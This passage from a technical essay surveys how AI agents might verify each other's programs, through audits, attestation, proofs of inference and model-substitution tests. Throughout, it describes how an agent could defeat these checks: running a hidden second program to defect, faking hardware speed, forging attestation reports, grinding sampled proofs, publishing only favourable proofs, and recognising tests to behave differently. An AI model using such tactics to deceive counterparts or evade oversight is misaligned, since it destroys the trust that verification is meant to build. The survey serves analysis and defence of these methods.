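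Cryptographers use a method called cut and choose to reduce the need to watch every step. Suppose $A$ supplies 20 supposedly identical machines. $B$ picks one at random to use and takes the other 19 apart. If $A$ has doctored one machine, $B$ has a 1 in 20 chance of using it, and otherwise finds it. If $A$ has doctored two or more, $B$ is certain to find at least one, because only one machine escapes inspection. This assumes that $B$ can recognise a doctored machine when it takes one apart.

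Two agents that run large operations far apart may need a copy of the new agent in each place. Each must then monitor both constructions, and the copies must stay consistent with each other and be able to detect impostors. Dai regards these as ordinary problems of running one program on several computers, which capable AIs could solve, and he prefers to analyse a single machine to leave them out.

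One such problem arises because each copy should cooperate only if it knows that the other has taken control at its end. If someone cuts the connection after the first copy has received its confirmation but before the second has, the first cooperates while the second defects. Dai suggested solving this by making that moment impossible to identify.

1. The copies take turns sending an encrypted 0 or 1, chosen at random.
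2. Neither may send more than one 1 beyond the number it has received.
3. A copy cooperates if it has received, say, 1,000 1s before a deadline. Otherwise it defects.

An attacker who can cut the connection but can't read or alter the messages has to guess when one copy has reached 1,000 and the other hasn't. The probability of a correct guess approaches zero as the target grows.

Dai doubts that Freeman's procedure is cheap enough for everyday use, and concludes that even superintelligent AIs may defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma unless the stakes are high. With the payoffs used here, mutual cooperation is worth 2 more to each agent than mutual defection, so neither would spend more than 2 on its share of the factory.

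A reader of his post proposed relying on a public record instead. If an agent's past one-shot games ended in mutual defection 87% of the time, mutual cooperation 12%, and one-sided cooperation 1%, the agent seems very good at matching its opponents. Dai replied that nobody could tell from the record why the agent cooperated. It may have wanted a good reputation, in which case it could defect as soon as nobody else would learn the result. Another reader noted that proof would be much easier if the agents already ran on chips that sign reports about their software.

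### Auditing logs

Alternatively, agents that would rather not shut down could let each other inspect their records. Player 2 may arrive at any time and read a log of player 1's computations, which must be consistent with player 1's displayed program and with everything player 1 has visibly done.

The auditor doesn't have to repeat all the work. If 1% of the logged steps are false and the auditor recalculates 500 steps chosen at random, the chance of missing every false one is less than 1%. But the auditor would probably miss a single false step among a million, and that step could change "cooperate" to "defect". A *probabilistically checkable proof* rewrites the record of a computation so that any error affects a large share of the new record. The auditor can then detect even one false step by reading a few random places.

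A perfect audit of this kind proves that player 1 ran the displayed program on the logged inputs and got the logged results. But player 1 may have run a second program at the same time and used it to choose its action, and the whole log would still be true. The auditor may discover the mismatch when player 1 visibly defects, but by then player 2 has cooperated and got −1. If player 1 acts through an account that player 2 doesn't know about, even the defection may stay hidden.

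The same gap affects a variant in which two agents build a watchdog program together. Each agent lets the watchdog read its code as the code runs, and the watchdog publishes a warning if it finds anything on an agreed list of forbidden patterns. Only the warnings are public, so neither agent has to show its code to the other. But the watchdog reads only the code an agent has given it access to.

An agent can show that a program ran by producing evidence from that program, but to show that nothing else ran, it has to account for every computer it could have used. Merging has the same problem, because watching the construction of $A'$ shows what $A'$ is but not whether a copy of $A$ still exists elsewhere.

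### Filling the spare capacity

One proposed remedy is to leave the other agent no computing power for a second program. Suppose player 1's machine can do 100 units of work per second and its displayed program needs 60. Player 2 demands that player 1 use the other 40 on puzzles that are hard to solve and easy to check.

Cryptographic hashes provide such puzzles. Player 2 sends a fresh number and asks for a second number that makes the hash of the two together begin with 20 zeros in binary. The only known way to find one is to keep trying numbers, which takes about a million attempts on average, while player 2 can check the answer with a single calculation. The time for any one puzzle varies widely by chance, but the total for 10,000 puzzles typically varies by only about 1%.

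For this to work, player 2 must know player 1's total capacity, how much of it the displayed program needs, and how fast the hardware can solve puzzles. If the machine can really do 110 units of work, player 1 has 10 to spare. If player 1 knows a way to solve the puzzles twice as fast, it needs only 20 units for them and can use the other 20 as it likes. It could also make its hardware look slow while player 2 measures it, by storing data inefficiently or discarding some results. Player 2 also can't tell from an answer which machine found it, so player 1 could send the puzzles to a computer that player 2 doesn't know about.

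Player 2 could reply by insisting on standard hardware that both sides understand in detail, then using timing as evidence of what ran. Suppose a piece of code takes 10 seconds on a known chip and at least 20 on the fastest known imitation of that chip. An answer after 10.5 seconds suggests that the code ran directly on the real chip, but it could also have come from a secretly modified chip or a faster imitation that player 2 didn't know about. Critics consider such surprises likely between highly capable AIs, since either may have discovered a technique or physical effect that the other hasn't.

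Filling a machine with useless work also leaves its owner unable to respond to an attack. The proposal's defender concedes this and expects the method to be useful mainly for short periods, such as an important negotiation, or between very unequal parties. A powerful agent might keep weaker ones busy with puzzles and protect them in return, much as a feudal lord might keep vassals too busy to plot.

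A more basic limit is that the program player 1 wants to hide can be very small. Puzzles could use up the capacity that a second large model would need to make plans in secret. But a rule that replaces "cooperate" with "defect" takes only a few instructions, and no measurement of a machine's capacity is precise enough to rule out room for them.

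## Hardware that reports which software it loaded

Two agents don't need to watch a factory if each already runs on a chip that the other trusts. *Remote attestation* is a signed statement from a chip about which software a machine loaded. Recent server processors from Intel and AMD and recent AI chips from NVIDIA can produce these statements. If an agent attaches one to its listing, the other agent doesn't have to rely on the first agent's word about what it is running.

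### From the chip to the published code

The software must first run where the rest of the machine can't interfere with it. A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is an isolated region of a processor and its memory. It can hold a single program or a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* explains that enclaves are meant to keep data private and computations correct even when an attacker controls the rest of the machine.

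An attestation then takes six steps.

1. The processor loads a program into the enclave and computes a cryptographic hash of what it loaded. This hash is the *measurement*.
2. The program starts and generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key inside the enclave and gives the public key to anyone who asks.
3. The verifier sends a *challenge*, a random number it has never used before.
4. The chip produces a report containing the measurement, the challenge, the program's public key and the version of the chip's own low-level software. It signs the report with an attestation key that it is supposed to keep secret.
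5. The verifier checks the signature. Certificates link the attestation key to a public key that the manufacturer has published, so the signature should come from a genuine chip. The challenge shows that nobody recorded the report earlier.
6. The verifier compiles the published source code and checks that the hash of the result equals the measurement.

The last step requires a *reproducible build*, meaning the same source code always compiles to exactly the same file. Without one, a reader can study the source but can't connect it to the measurement. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes this problem at two cloud providers. Google publishes the startup software for its protected virtual machines as a compiled file, without the source. Microsoft has published the source of the layer that its reports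 measure, but outsiders can't rebuild the file from it.

### Two agents show each other their programs

Suppose two AI agents, each on its owner's server, want to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They agree on a version of Tennenholtz's text-matching program that compares measurements instead of texts. The program can't contain its own hash, because adding the hash to the file would change the file's hash, so it reads the measurement from its chip when it starts.

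1. Each owner compiles the agreed program and loads it into an enclave.
2. Each program sends the other a challenge.
3. Each program returns a signed report with its measurement, the challenge it received and its public key.
4. Each program checks the other's report, finds its own measurement there and chooses to cooperate.
5. Each program signs its move with its private key. The other side accepts only a move with that signature.

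If player 2 loads a program that always defects, that program's measurement is different and player 1's program defects too. Player 2 could instead load the agreed program, obtain an accurate report and then try to act through another program. But that second program doesn't have the private key, so it can't sign a valid move, and neither can a program that replaces the first one after the inspection. The signature in the last step therefore ties the displayed program to the action, provided that only the key can authorise the action, as with a payment from a particular account.

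The programs don't have to be identical. DupocBot could receive the other agent's source code, compile it, check the compiled program's hash against the measurement and then search for its proof. An $\epsilon$-grounded FairBot could use the same check to confirm that its copy of the other program matches the original before simulating it.

The hardware does not stop the owner from switching off the machine (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). Suppose both programs choose to cooperate by making a payment, and player 1's payment goes out first. If player 2 switches off its machine before its own payment goes out, player 2 gets 3 and player 1 gets −1. The agents can prevent this outcome by sending their signed moves to a smart contract that carries out both payments or neither.

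### What the report does not cover

The measurement describes the software the processor loaded at the start. If the program later downloads a new component, the measurement stays the same. A programmer can make the program hash each new file before running it and add the hash to later reports.

The report also leaves out the program's inputs, such as a language model's instructions and stored notes, unless the measured program fixes or records them. Inputs can contain code. *Physical integrity* describes BadAML, an attack published in 2025 that uses configuration tables the host machine supplies at startup. The protected operating system executes code in those tables, and that code can reach the system's private memory. If the report omits the tables, it can show nothing wrong even when the host controls what happens inside the protected system.

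A report about one machine also does not rule out that another program, running on a different machine, decides the agent's choice. Auditing logs and merging leave the same gap.

Finally, a hash only identifies a program. If player 1 attests to a file of billions of weights, player 2 learns that player 1 loaded those weights, but predicting what they will do is as hard as before. Attestation does make testing more useful, because if player 2 has a copy of the same weights, it knows that its tests apply to the model player 1 loaded. However, the model may still recognise a test and behave differently.

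### What companies and researchers have built

Apple uses attestation to reassure people about their privacy. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service announced in 2024 that runs AI models too large for a phone on Apple's servers. Apple promised to publish the software images of every production build, and the user's device sends data only to a server whose attestation matches published software. Willison (2024) considered these enforceable guarantees the most impressive part of the design. The device checks the attestation, so ordinary users benefit without needing technical knowledge.

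Trail of Bits, a security company, objected in its review *PCC* (2024) that the guarantees are limited because Apple in effect owns the attestation keys. Someone who suspects Apple of running different software must trust Apple's chips to reveal it.

Apple has since partly answered this objection. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extending the service to Google's data centres, using Intel processors, NVIDIA chips and Google's Titan security chip. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so a dishonest vendor would need another's help to pass off false software. Apple also keeps a record of all the Google hardware in the service, which it can add to but not rewrite. Apple alone still decides which software its devices accept. It planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview.

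Large models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors, or GPUs, so a report that covers only the main processor leaves out the chip that does most of the computing. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain how NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips close this gap. The factory fuses a key into each GPU, the GPU runs only low-level software that NVIDIA has signed, and programs start only after attestation succeeds. The GPU works with an enclave on an Intel or AMD processor and encrypts the data that passes between them. When several GPUs work together, Blackwell chips encrypt the traffic between them, but Hopper chips do not.

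Intel (2026) documents a service that checks the processor's enclave and the NVIDIA GPUs in one procedure. NVIDIA reports minimal slowdowns in its own tests with the language model Qwen 3.5. An agent that runs on a large model can therefore get a report about all the main hardware it uses, probably with a tolerable slowdown. The GPU's part of the report identifies the chip and its low-level software, so the measured program must check the model's weights itself.

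### An account that only the program controls

A 2024 experiment called tee_hee tried to remove the kind of control that let Tennenholtz's disk owner ignore the shared computer's output. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes how tee_hee's makers gave an AI agent sole control of an account on the social network X.

1. The makers gave a program in an Intel enclave the passwords for an email account and an X account.
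2. The program replaced both passwords with new ones that it generated inside the enclave.
3. It removed every other way into the X account, including phone numbers, connected apps and open sessions.
4. It then obtained an attestation report that contained the account's name.

Anyone could compare the measurement in the report with the published code. The code produces a report naming the account only after it has taken over the account, so the report also shows who held the password at that time. For an agent that wants to make a commitment, this is as useful as the measurement, because it connects the attested program to an account it can act through.

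The makers disclosed limits to this control. After seven days the program released the passwords to them, so they could recover the account or move it to a new agent. They could also switch off the machine. Most importantly for an observer, the language model ran outside the enclave, so the report covered the code that posted the messages but not the model that wrote them. The program sent its requests to a company called OpenRouter, which the makers trusted to run the right model.

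### Agents that negotiate inside an enclave

Two agents can also share one enclave. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this to an inventor who wants to sell an idea. Buyers won't pay for an idea they haven't seen, but once they see it, they can take it without paying. The inventor therefore keeps the idea secret, and the sale fails.

In their proposal, the inventor's agent reveals the idea to the buyer's agent inside the enclave. If both accept a price, the buyer gets the idea and the inventor gets the payment. If either refuses, the enclave deletes everything. The enclave is much like the secure box that DiGiovanni and Clifton imagined for disclosing private information, but people can already buy the hardware for it.

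Suppose the idea is worth $100,000 with the buyer's investment and $40,000 if the inventor develops it alone. The agents split the $60,000 gain equally, so the inventor gets $70,000 and the buyer gets $30,000. Without the enclave, the inventor gets $40,000 and the buyer gets nothing. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure and a sale at a price that gives this split are the only equilibrium outcome, provided that the agents serve their owners faithfully and the enclave is secure enough for the value it protects.

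They also estimate how much value is safe. The inventor can divide the secret among enclaves from different providers, so that $k$ of them must collude to steal it. Let $p$ be the chance of detecting each provider's breach, $C$ the penalty each colluder pays if anyone detects the theft, and $\omega$ the value of the secret. Nobody detects the theft with probability $(1-p)^k$, and each colluder then gets $\omega/k$. Theft doesn't pay if

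$$(1-p)^k\,\frac{\omega}{k} \le \left[1-(1-p)^k\right] C, \quad \text{that is, if } \omega \le \frac{k\left[1-(1-p)^k\right]}{(1-p)^k}\,C.$$

With $p = 0.5$, one enclave protects a secret worth up to $C$, and three protect one worth up to $21C$. With $p = 0.01$, even three protect less than $0.1C$. The arrangement's safety therefore depends heavily on someone noticing a breach.

An agent must also recognise when it is safe to reveal information. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models play an inventor's agent answering a buyer's question. They varied what the models read about their surroundings and ran each of ten inventions five times under each condition, for a total of 2,000 runs. Another model scored how much each answer revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

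| What the agent read | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.303 |
| It is in an enclave | 0.445 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation check failed | 0.091 |

A failed check made all ten models reveal less. A passed check had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.531. Bottazzi and Park conclude that current models reliably detect danger but can't reliably verify safety.

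Their second conclusion is harsher than the experiment supports. No model ran in an enclave, and the experimenters supplied the "passed" result as text, with no signature to check, so distrusting it was correct. The experiment does show that a language model's only evidence is what someone puts in its input. Ordinary code inside the enclave should therefore verify the other side's report before giving the model any secrets to discuss.

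### How researchers forged reports

In September and October 2025, researchers published two attacks that let someone with physical access to a server forge attestation reports. *Physical integrity* reports that WireTap, which targeted an older Intel design, took under 45 minutes and less than $1,000 of equipment. It reports that TEE.fail, which extended the method to machines with the newer DDR5 memory, took about 15 minutes and equipment at about the same price. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, puts the time at three minutes and adds that the attacker must also control the core of the machine's operating system.

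Both attacks exposed the attestation key. Someone who has that key can sign a report with any measurement, whatever software is running, and the report will still verify against the manufacturer's certificates. TEE.fail forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's checks gave it the highest trust rating. WireTap used a forged report to join a test version of a blockchain called Secret Network and received a secret meant only for genuine enclaves.

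According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail works against Intel's and AMD's enclaves for virtual machines, and an attacker can use the stolen keys against NVIDIA's protections too. Two months earlier, Nertney and Mandakolathur had listed protection against devices attached to memory connections as one of NVIDIA's goals. An attested GPU can't make up for a processor whose attestation key has leaked.

The manufacturers did not offer a repair. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its product does not protect against such physical attacks, and for the same reason AMD stated in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. *Physical integrity* adds that a software update can't remove the weakness, so it lasts as long as the hardware.

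*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* had already pointed out in June 2025 that Intel and AMD exclude sophisticated physical attacks, and that users must therefore trust the place where the machine is kept. The later attacks showed how little money and time it takes to exploit that exclusion.

A newer attack, Fabricked, works through the host's own software and needs no physical access, so physical security at the data centre doesn't prevent it. Tom's Hardware reports that it lets a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of AMD's protected virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. Researchers presented the attack in a paper for the USENIX Security conference in 2026, and it succeeded every time in their tests.

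Unmitigated Risk lists an earlier flaw in how AMD processors check updates to their own internal instructions. In February 2025, Google found the flaw, which let someone load malicious instructions beneath an enclave. Manufacturers can often fix flaws in software or updatable chip code. A chip's report states which version it runs, so a verifier can reject machines that still have the old one. This protects only against flaws that someone has found and disclosed.

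### Who has to be trusted

A verifier who accepts an attestation report trusts the manufacturer to design the chip correctly and to keep its signing keys safe. *Physical integrity* speculates that Intel and AMD keep the basic secret keys of the chips they sell, and that a government could order them to hand the keys over. If so, that government could help someone forge reports without touching the machine.

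The verifier also has to trust whoever physically holds the machine, but a standard report doesn't identify the holder. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains that a remote verifier can't tell where the machine is or whether someone is relaying the report from a different place. The engineer at Ritual notes that he could run Google's published startup file in his own basement and get a report that looks exactly like one from Google's data centre.

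Several schemes try to add the missing information. Microsoft and Amazon sign statements that a machine runs in their own cloud. Intel has published a standard that lets any operator sign for the chips it controls, but *Physical integrity* reports that the tools for using it were not yet available. In another scheme, people inspect the hardware and record who holds it. All the blockchain networks that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could run a machine or began to do so.

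These measures suit a customer who rents a machine from a cloud provider. The customer mainly needs protection from people other than the provider, because a provider that stole from its customers would risk its whole business. An outsider would have to get past guards and locks, and an employee might leave traces or talk.

When player 2 owns the machine that runs its agent, the report is supposed to protect player 1 from the machine's owner. Player 2 has physical access to the machine, controls its operating system and can tamper with it for as long as it likes, with nobody there to notice. In the formula of Stephenson and colleagues, $p$ is then close to zero, so the enclaves provide almost no protection. If player 2 can forge reports unnoticed, it can deviate without being detected, so both agents defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma even if player 1's report is honest.

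Forging a report has a cost, which works like the cost of rewriting a program after inspection. Suppose each unit of payoff is worth $10. A player who defects against a cooperator gains $10 more than by cooperating, so spending $1,000 to steal a key for one game makes no sense, and a report from player 2's own machine is good enough. But a stolen key can be reused, so the player recovers the $1,000 after 100 games against opponents who don't warn each other. If each unit is worth $2,000, the player recovers it in the first game.

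When the stakes are larger and the agents cannot find a proof that needs no trusted chip, they can both rent machines from a provider with no interest in their deal. The provider then fills much of the role of Tennenholtz's referee, and the hardware limits what its staff can do unnoticed. This fails if the provider is also a player, as Google would be if its agent negotiated from a Google data centre. The other side could insist on a rival's data centre, but Google would then have to trust the rival.

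## Proofs and outside tests of which model produced an output

An agent's owner can show which model produced an output without asking the other side to trust a chip. The owner publishes a hash of the model's weights, runs the model, and attaches a *proof of inference*, a file showing that this output came from those weights on this input. The proof doesn't rely on a signing key, so it can't be forged by stealing one, as a chip's attestation report can.

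### How a proof of inference works

A language model computes in layers, each of which turns a long list of numbers into another and passes it on. Wang's *NanoZK* (2026) proves the computation one layer at a time.

1. The prover publishes a commitment to the weights, a single hash computed from the hashes of all their parts.
2. It runs the model on the prompt and commits to the numbers that pass from each layer to the next.
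3. For each layer, it proves that the committed output follows from the committed input and the weights behind the published hash.
4. The verifier checks every layer's proof and checks that each layer starts from the numbers the previous one ended with. It also checks the first commitment against the prompt and the last against the reply.

Checking must take much less computation than running the model, or the verifier might as well run it. Most of the computation in a layer is matrix multiplication. Suppose the prover claims that $WX = Y$, where each matrix is 5,000 by 5,000. Recomputing the product takes 125 billion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random column of 5,000 numbers, $r$, and check that $W(Xr) = Yr$, which takes 75 million. In arithmetic modulo a prime near two billion, a wrong $Y$ passes this check with a probability of at most about one in two billion, provided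 that the prover fixed $Y$ before seeing $r$. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) uses this check, which Freivalds published in 1977, as a quick diagnostic. Full proof systems use random challenges in a similar way for the rest of the computation, and they work even when the verifier holds only commitments to the matrices.

A proof system is *sound* if a prover has only a negligible chance of getting the verifier to accept a false claim. (DupocBot's proof system was sound in a different sense, that everything it proves is true.) Wang's bound adds up the chances that each part of the proof fails, and is about $10^{-37}$ for a model with 12 layers. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, puts the error of another system at $2^{-103}$, or about one in $10^{31}$. Both figures hold only if nobody can break the underlying cryptography.

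Soundness covers only the equations that the designers wrote down. Solberg's system computes modulo a prime, where equations that are false in ordinary arithmetic can hold. For example, 3 + 5 equals 1 modulo 7. Solberg therefore bounds every quantity so that wraparound cannot make a false equation hold.

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the verifier without revealing the weights. To show that a proof has this property, cryptographers describe how someone who doesn't know the weights, but can choose the verifier's challenges in advance, could produce a file that looks the same as a real proof. The real proof therefore can't contain usable information about the weights. Solberg's system lacks this property, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model. FlashProve, a prototype that the AI company Anthropic and several partners published in November 2026, hides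 the weights. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), its commitment covers roughly 16 million requests, after which the owner has to make a new one.

Like a chip's measurement, a commitment only identifies a model, which may be one that always defects.

### Random choices and rounding

Most language models pick their words partly at random, and a proof has to account for this. Suppose a model gives "cooperate" a probability of 0.9 and "defect" 0.1. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs "cooperate" if the number is below 0.9. With that number fixed, the choice is fixed too, so the proof can treat the number as another input.

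If player 1 picks that number, it can rerun the model until it outputs "defect", which takes ten tries on average, and then prove only that run. The proof is valid because the committed model did produce "defect" from that prompt and that number. Solberg prevents this by deriving the random numbers from a value that the client supplies. But if player 2 supplies the value and has a copy of the weights, it could search for a value that makes player 1's model cooperate. To be fair to both, the players could each send a hash of their own random number, then reveal the numbers and combine them. A player who refuses to reveal its number would have to count as a defector.

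FlashProve avoids the problem by checking the reply against the model's highest-scoring words, with no sampling. Solberg points out that FlashProve accepts a reply that someone has cut short as a valid shorter reply, whereas Sable also proves that the model stopped where the reply stops. If an agent writes "cooperate if they pay first, otherwise defect", cutting the reply after the first word removes the condition on cooperating.

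Rounding causes more trouble than sampling. Computers normally run these models in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every step, so the result depends on the order in which a GPU adds numbers. That order can change with the other requests the GPU is handling. A proof needs a function with one correct output for each input, so Sable and FlashProve both replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

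The owner then has to serve that version. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token (word fragment) as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated with ordinary arithmetic matched the top choices of FlashProve's whole-number model throughout. So an honest owner who serves the ordinary model can't count on proving that it produced the replies. Tests of the ordinary model also may not fully carry over to the provable version. On two standard benchmarks, Sable's versions of two other Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals. This is reassuring about average performance, but it is weak evidence about a single close decision.

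*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to prove ordinary, randomly sampled replies without changing how a company serves its model. This would remove most of these difficulties, but the paper is a preprint by one independent researcher and lists part of the zero-knowledge argument as still open. It reports a time of 450 seconds for a proof involving a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

### What a proof costs

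For a long time, proofs for language models were too slow to use. zkLLM (2024) handled models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for one zkLLM inference with a 7-billion-parameter model. *DiFR* (2025) gives 803 seconds for one pass through the 13-billion-parameter version, plus 986 seconds to commit to the model.

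The newest systems produce proofs for much larger models. *Maverick* (2026), a paper that shares its name with the Llama model FlashProve uses, gives FlashProve's time for a single request. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) gives a figure for a small model without a GPU.

| Source of the figure | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds, one GPU |
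| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds, one GPU |
| *Maverick*, on FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | One token after a 1,024-token prompt | 58.8 seconds, one GPU |
| Lim and Yong | Llama-2-70B | 5 of the 163 parts of the computation | 1,259 seconds, no GPU |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 seconds, no GPU |

FlashProve is more efficient when it proves many requests together. Help Net Security gives its speed as about 110 tokens per second, or roughly nine seconds for each 1,024-token request. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so proving its output takes less computation than its size suggests. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens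 with the same model.

A FlashProve proof is about 19 MB, and a single processor thread checks it in about 21 seconds. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is about seven times as large and takes 19 seconds to check. Solberg puts the cost of making it at 6.4 cents, 41 to 50 times the cost of running the model alone. That is far too much for every reply of a busy chatbot, but negligible for two agents dividing $10,000. The limit on length might be a problem for them, since FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens and an agent's instructions and notes can easily run to more.

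*Maverick* suggests a less demanding method for a client that only has to convince itself. The client checks the server's matrix multiplications as they happen, using 3.3 GB of stored data instead of about 400 GB of weights, and the server does no extra work.

Lim and Yong save work by proving only a sample of the 163 parts. The prover first commits to the numbers at every boundary between parts. The verifier then receives proofs of the first and last parts, which tie the computation to the prompt and the answer, and of three others chosen at random from the remaining 161. If exactly one of those 161 is false, the sample includes it with probability 3/161, or 1.9%.

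This is too weak for the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player that fakes one part to turn "cooperate" into "defect" faces the same choice as one that rewrites its program after inspection, so the chance of detection has to be at least 1/3. That would require checking 54 random parts instead of three. The prover must also be unable to influence which parts are checked. If the software derives the sample from the prover's own commitments, the prover can alter them slightly and try again until the sample misses the false part. Lim and Yong found that one such attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on the small model GPT-2. They recommend a random challenge from outside, issued after the prover has registered a single set of commitments.

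### Comparing outputs from outside

Most AI services give customers text without proof of which model produced it. Customers can still test whether the text looks like the advertised model's output. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test for models with public weights, which let the tester run the genuine model for comparison.

1. The tester picks 25 prompts, each of which asks the model to continue a snippet from Wikipedia.
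2. The tester collects about ten continuations per prompt from the service, and as many from the genuine model.
3. For any two continuations of the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which they agree.
4. The test compares the average agreement within each set with the average agreement between the sets. The distance is the sum of the two averages within the sets, minus twice the average between them.
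5. If the distance is larger than chance would normally produce with two sets from the same model, the service fails.

A model might answer a question with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, while a service answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" otherwise. Two answers from the model agree with probability 0.82, two from the service with probability 0.52, and one from the model and one from the service with probability 0.58. The distance is $0.82 + 0.52 - 2 \times 0.58 = 0.18$. If the service ran the genuine model, the distance would be zero.

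In simulations, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, though it was much weaker at detecting a mild reduction in numerical precision. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies, with each endpoint offering one of four Llama models. Eleven endpoints (35%) differed from the weights Meta had published. One company's version of a small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 was.

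The result doesn't show that eleven endpoints cheated. A company may have compressed the weights, added a watermark or set up the sampling incorrectly. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that none of the companies saw the results before publication.)

### Substitutions that the tests miss

Gao and colleagues did not design their test for a company trying to evade it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several tests against such a company. One of the easiest ways for such a company to evade detection is *quantization*, which stores each of the model's weights with fewer digits.

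| Test | What Cai and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise the model's writing | 49% to 52% correct on quantized versions, where guessing gets 50% |
| Ask the model what it is | At best it names its family and developer, and hidden instructions can change the answer |
| Model Equality Testing | No better than chance when the company substituted a quantized model in 20% of replies |
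| Compare benchmark scores | Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on one benchmark and its quantized version 77.8% |
| Require identical text with sampling turned off | Honest services failed too, because of rounding |
| Compare the probabilities the model gave its words | The strongest test, but it needs the genuine weights and a service that reveals these probabilities |

The classifier fails only on closely related models. Earlier work had reached about 98% accuracy at telling different models apart. Substitution is harder to catch when a service sends only a fraction $\epsilon$ of requests to another model, because the distance in Gao and colleagues' test is then multiplied by $\epsilon^2$. When $\epsilon$ is 20%, only 4% of the distance is left, so the 0.18 in the example falls to 0.0072.

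A company can also recognise likely test prompts and send them to the genuine model. The same evasion defeats black-box tests of an agent's disposition. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test reliably catches a determined company, and they recommend hardware attestation.

Newer tests do better on some of these weak points. *KBF* (2026) asks questions near the limit of a model's knowledge, where the genuine model answers consistently and a cheaper one tends to answer differently. In a trial with 16 commercial endpoints, it caught all 155 substitutions and flagged none of the 16 controls that used the genuine model. With so few controls, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 17%.

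*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls substitution in a fraction of replies *dilution* and builds an audit for it. *API-TAIL* (2026), a company preprint, looks for single replies that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. A legitimate change of settings shifts all the replies a little, whereas dilution leaves a few odd ones among normal ones. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also estimates the share of requests sent to a substitute. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' test, among others, on unofficial resellers and found several whose output differed from the official models'. It warns against treating a pass as a certificate, since the test compares only the replies the tester collected.

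All these audits test for frequent substitution by a company trying to save money, but a player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma needs to substitute only once. If the genuine model would defect 1% of the time, a single "defect" from another program could also have come from the genuine model. Comparing texts therefore can't show where it came from, though a proof of inference can.

### From a proved output to the next move

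Suppose player 1 sends player 2 a valid proof that its committed model answered "cooperate" when given a description of their game. Unlike a code listing, the proof can't be false, so player 2 knows that the model gives that answer on that input.

As with an audited log, player 1 may still act through another program. The proof doesn't show that the model ran before player 1 acted, because player 1 can produce the proof afterwards. Lim and Yong make the same point about a company that serves an ordinary model and later proves a rerun of the whole-number version.

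A smart contract could close this gap for any money it holds. Both players would register their commitments and deposit the money, and the contract would pay out only on a proved answer to an agreed input. The proved output would be the action, as in Tennenholtz's game, and a missing proof would count as defection. Proofs of 19 MB or more are much too large for this today. Solberg is working on a second, smaller proof that the first one passed its check, but has built only parts of it.

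The next answer may also come from a different model. Each proof covers only one output, so player 2 has to demand a proof every time and reject any answer without one. A collection of past proofs can mislead because player 1 chooses which outputs to prove. If its model cooperated in 700 games and defected in 300, player 1 can publish valid proofs for only the 700 games in which it cooperated.

Even a complete record describes only inputs that the model has already seen. To know what the model will choose next, player 2 has to run it or reason about its weights. With public weights, the whole-number version is a real help here. Player 2 can run it on the agreed input, with the agreed random number, and get exactly the answer that player 1 will have to prove. (If player 1's input depends on what player 2 decides, the regress of mutual simulation returns.)

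This isn't possible when the weights are secret. A zero-knowledge proof can show player 2 that the same hidden model has made every choice so far, but player 2 learns no more about the next choice than from a black-box test. Player 2 could also rely on an outside evaluator who has had full access to the model. According to Infobae, one use Anthropic has in mind for such proofs is showing that the model an evaluator tested is the one the public gets. Player 2 would then know that the evaluator's findings apply to the model in the game, though the evaluator may never have tried an input like the one in player 2's game.

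## Why no verification can reach a causally isolated agent

Every method of checking another agent's code starts with receiving something from that agent. Two agents are *causally isolated* if neither can ever send anything to the other.

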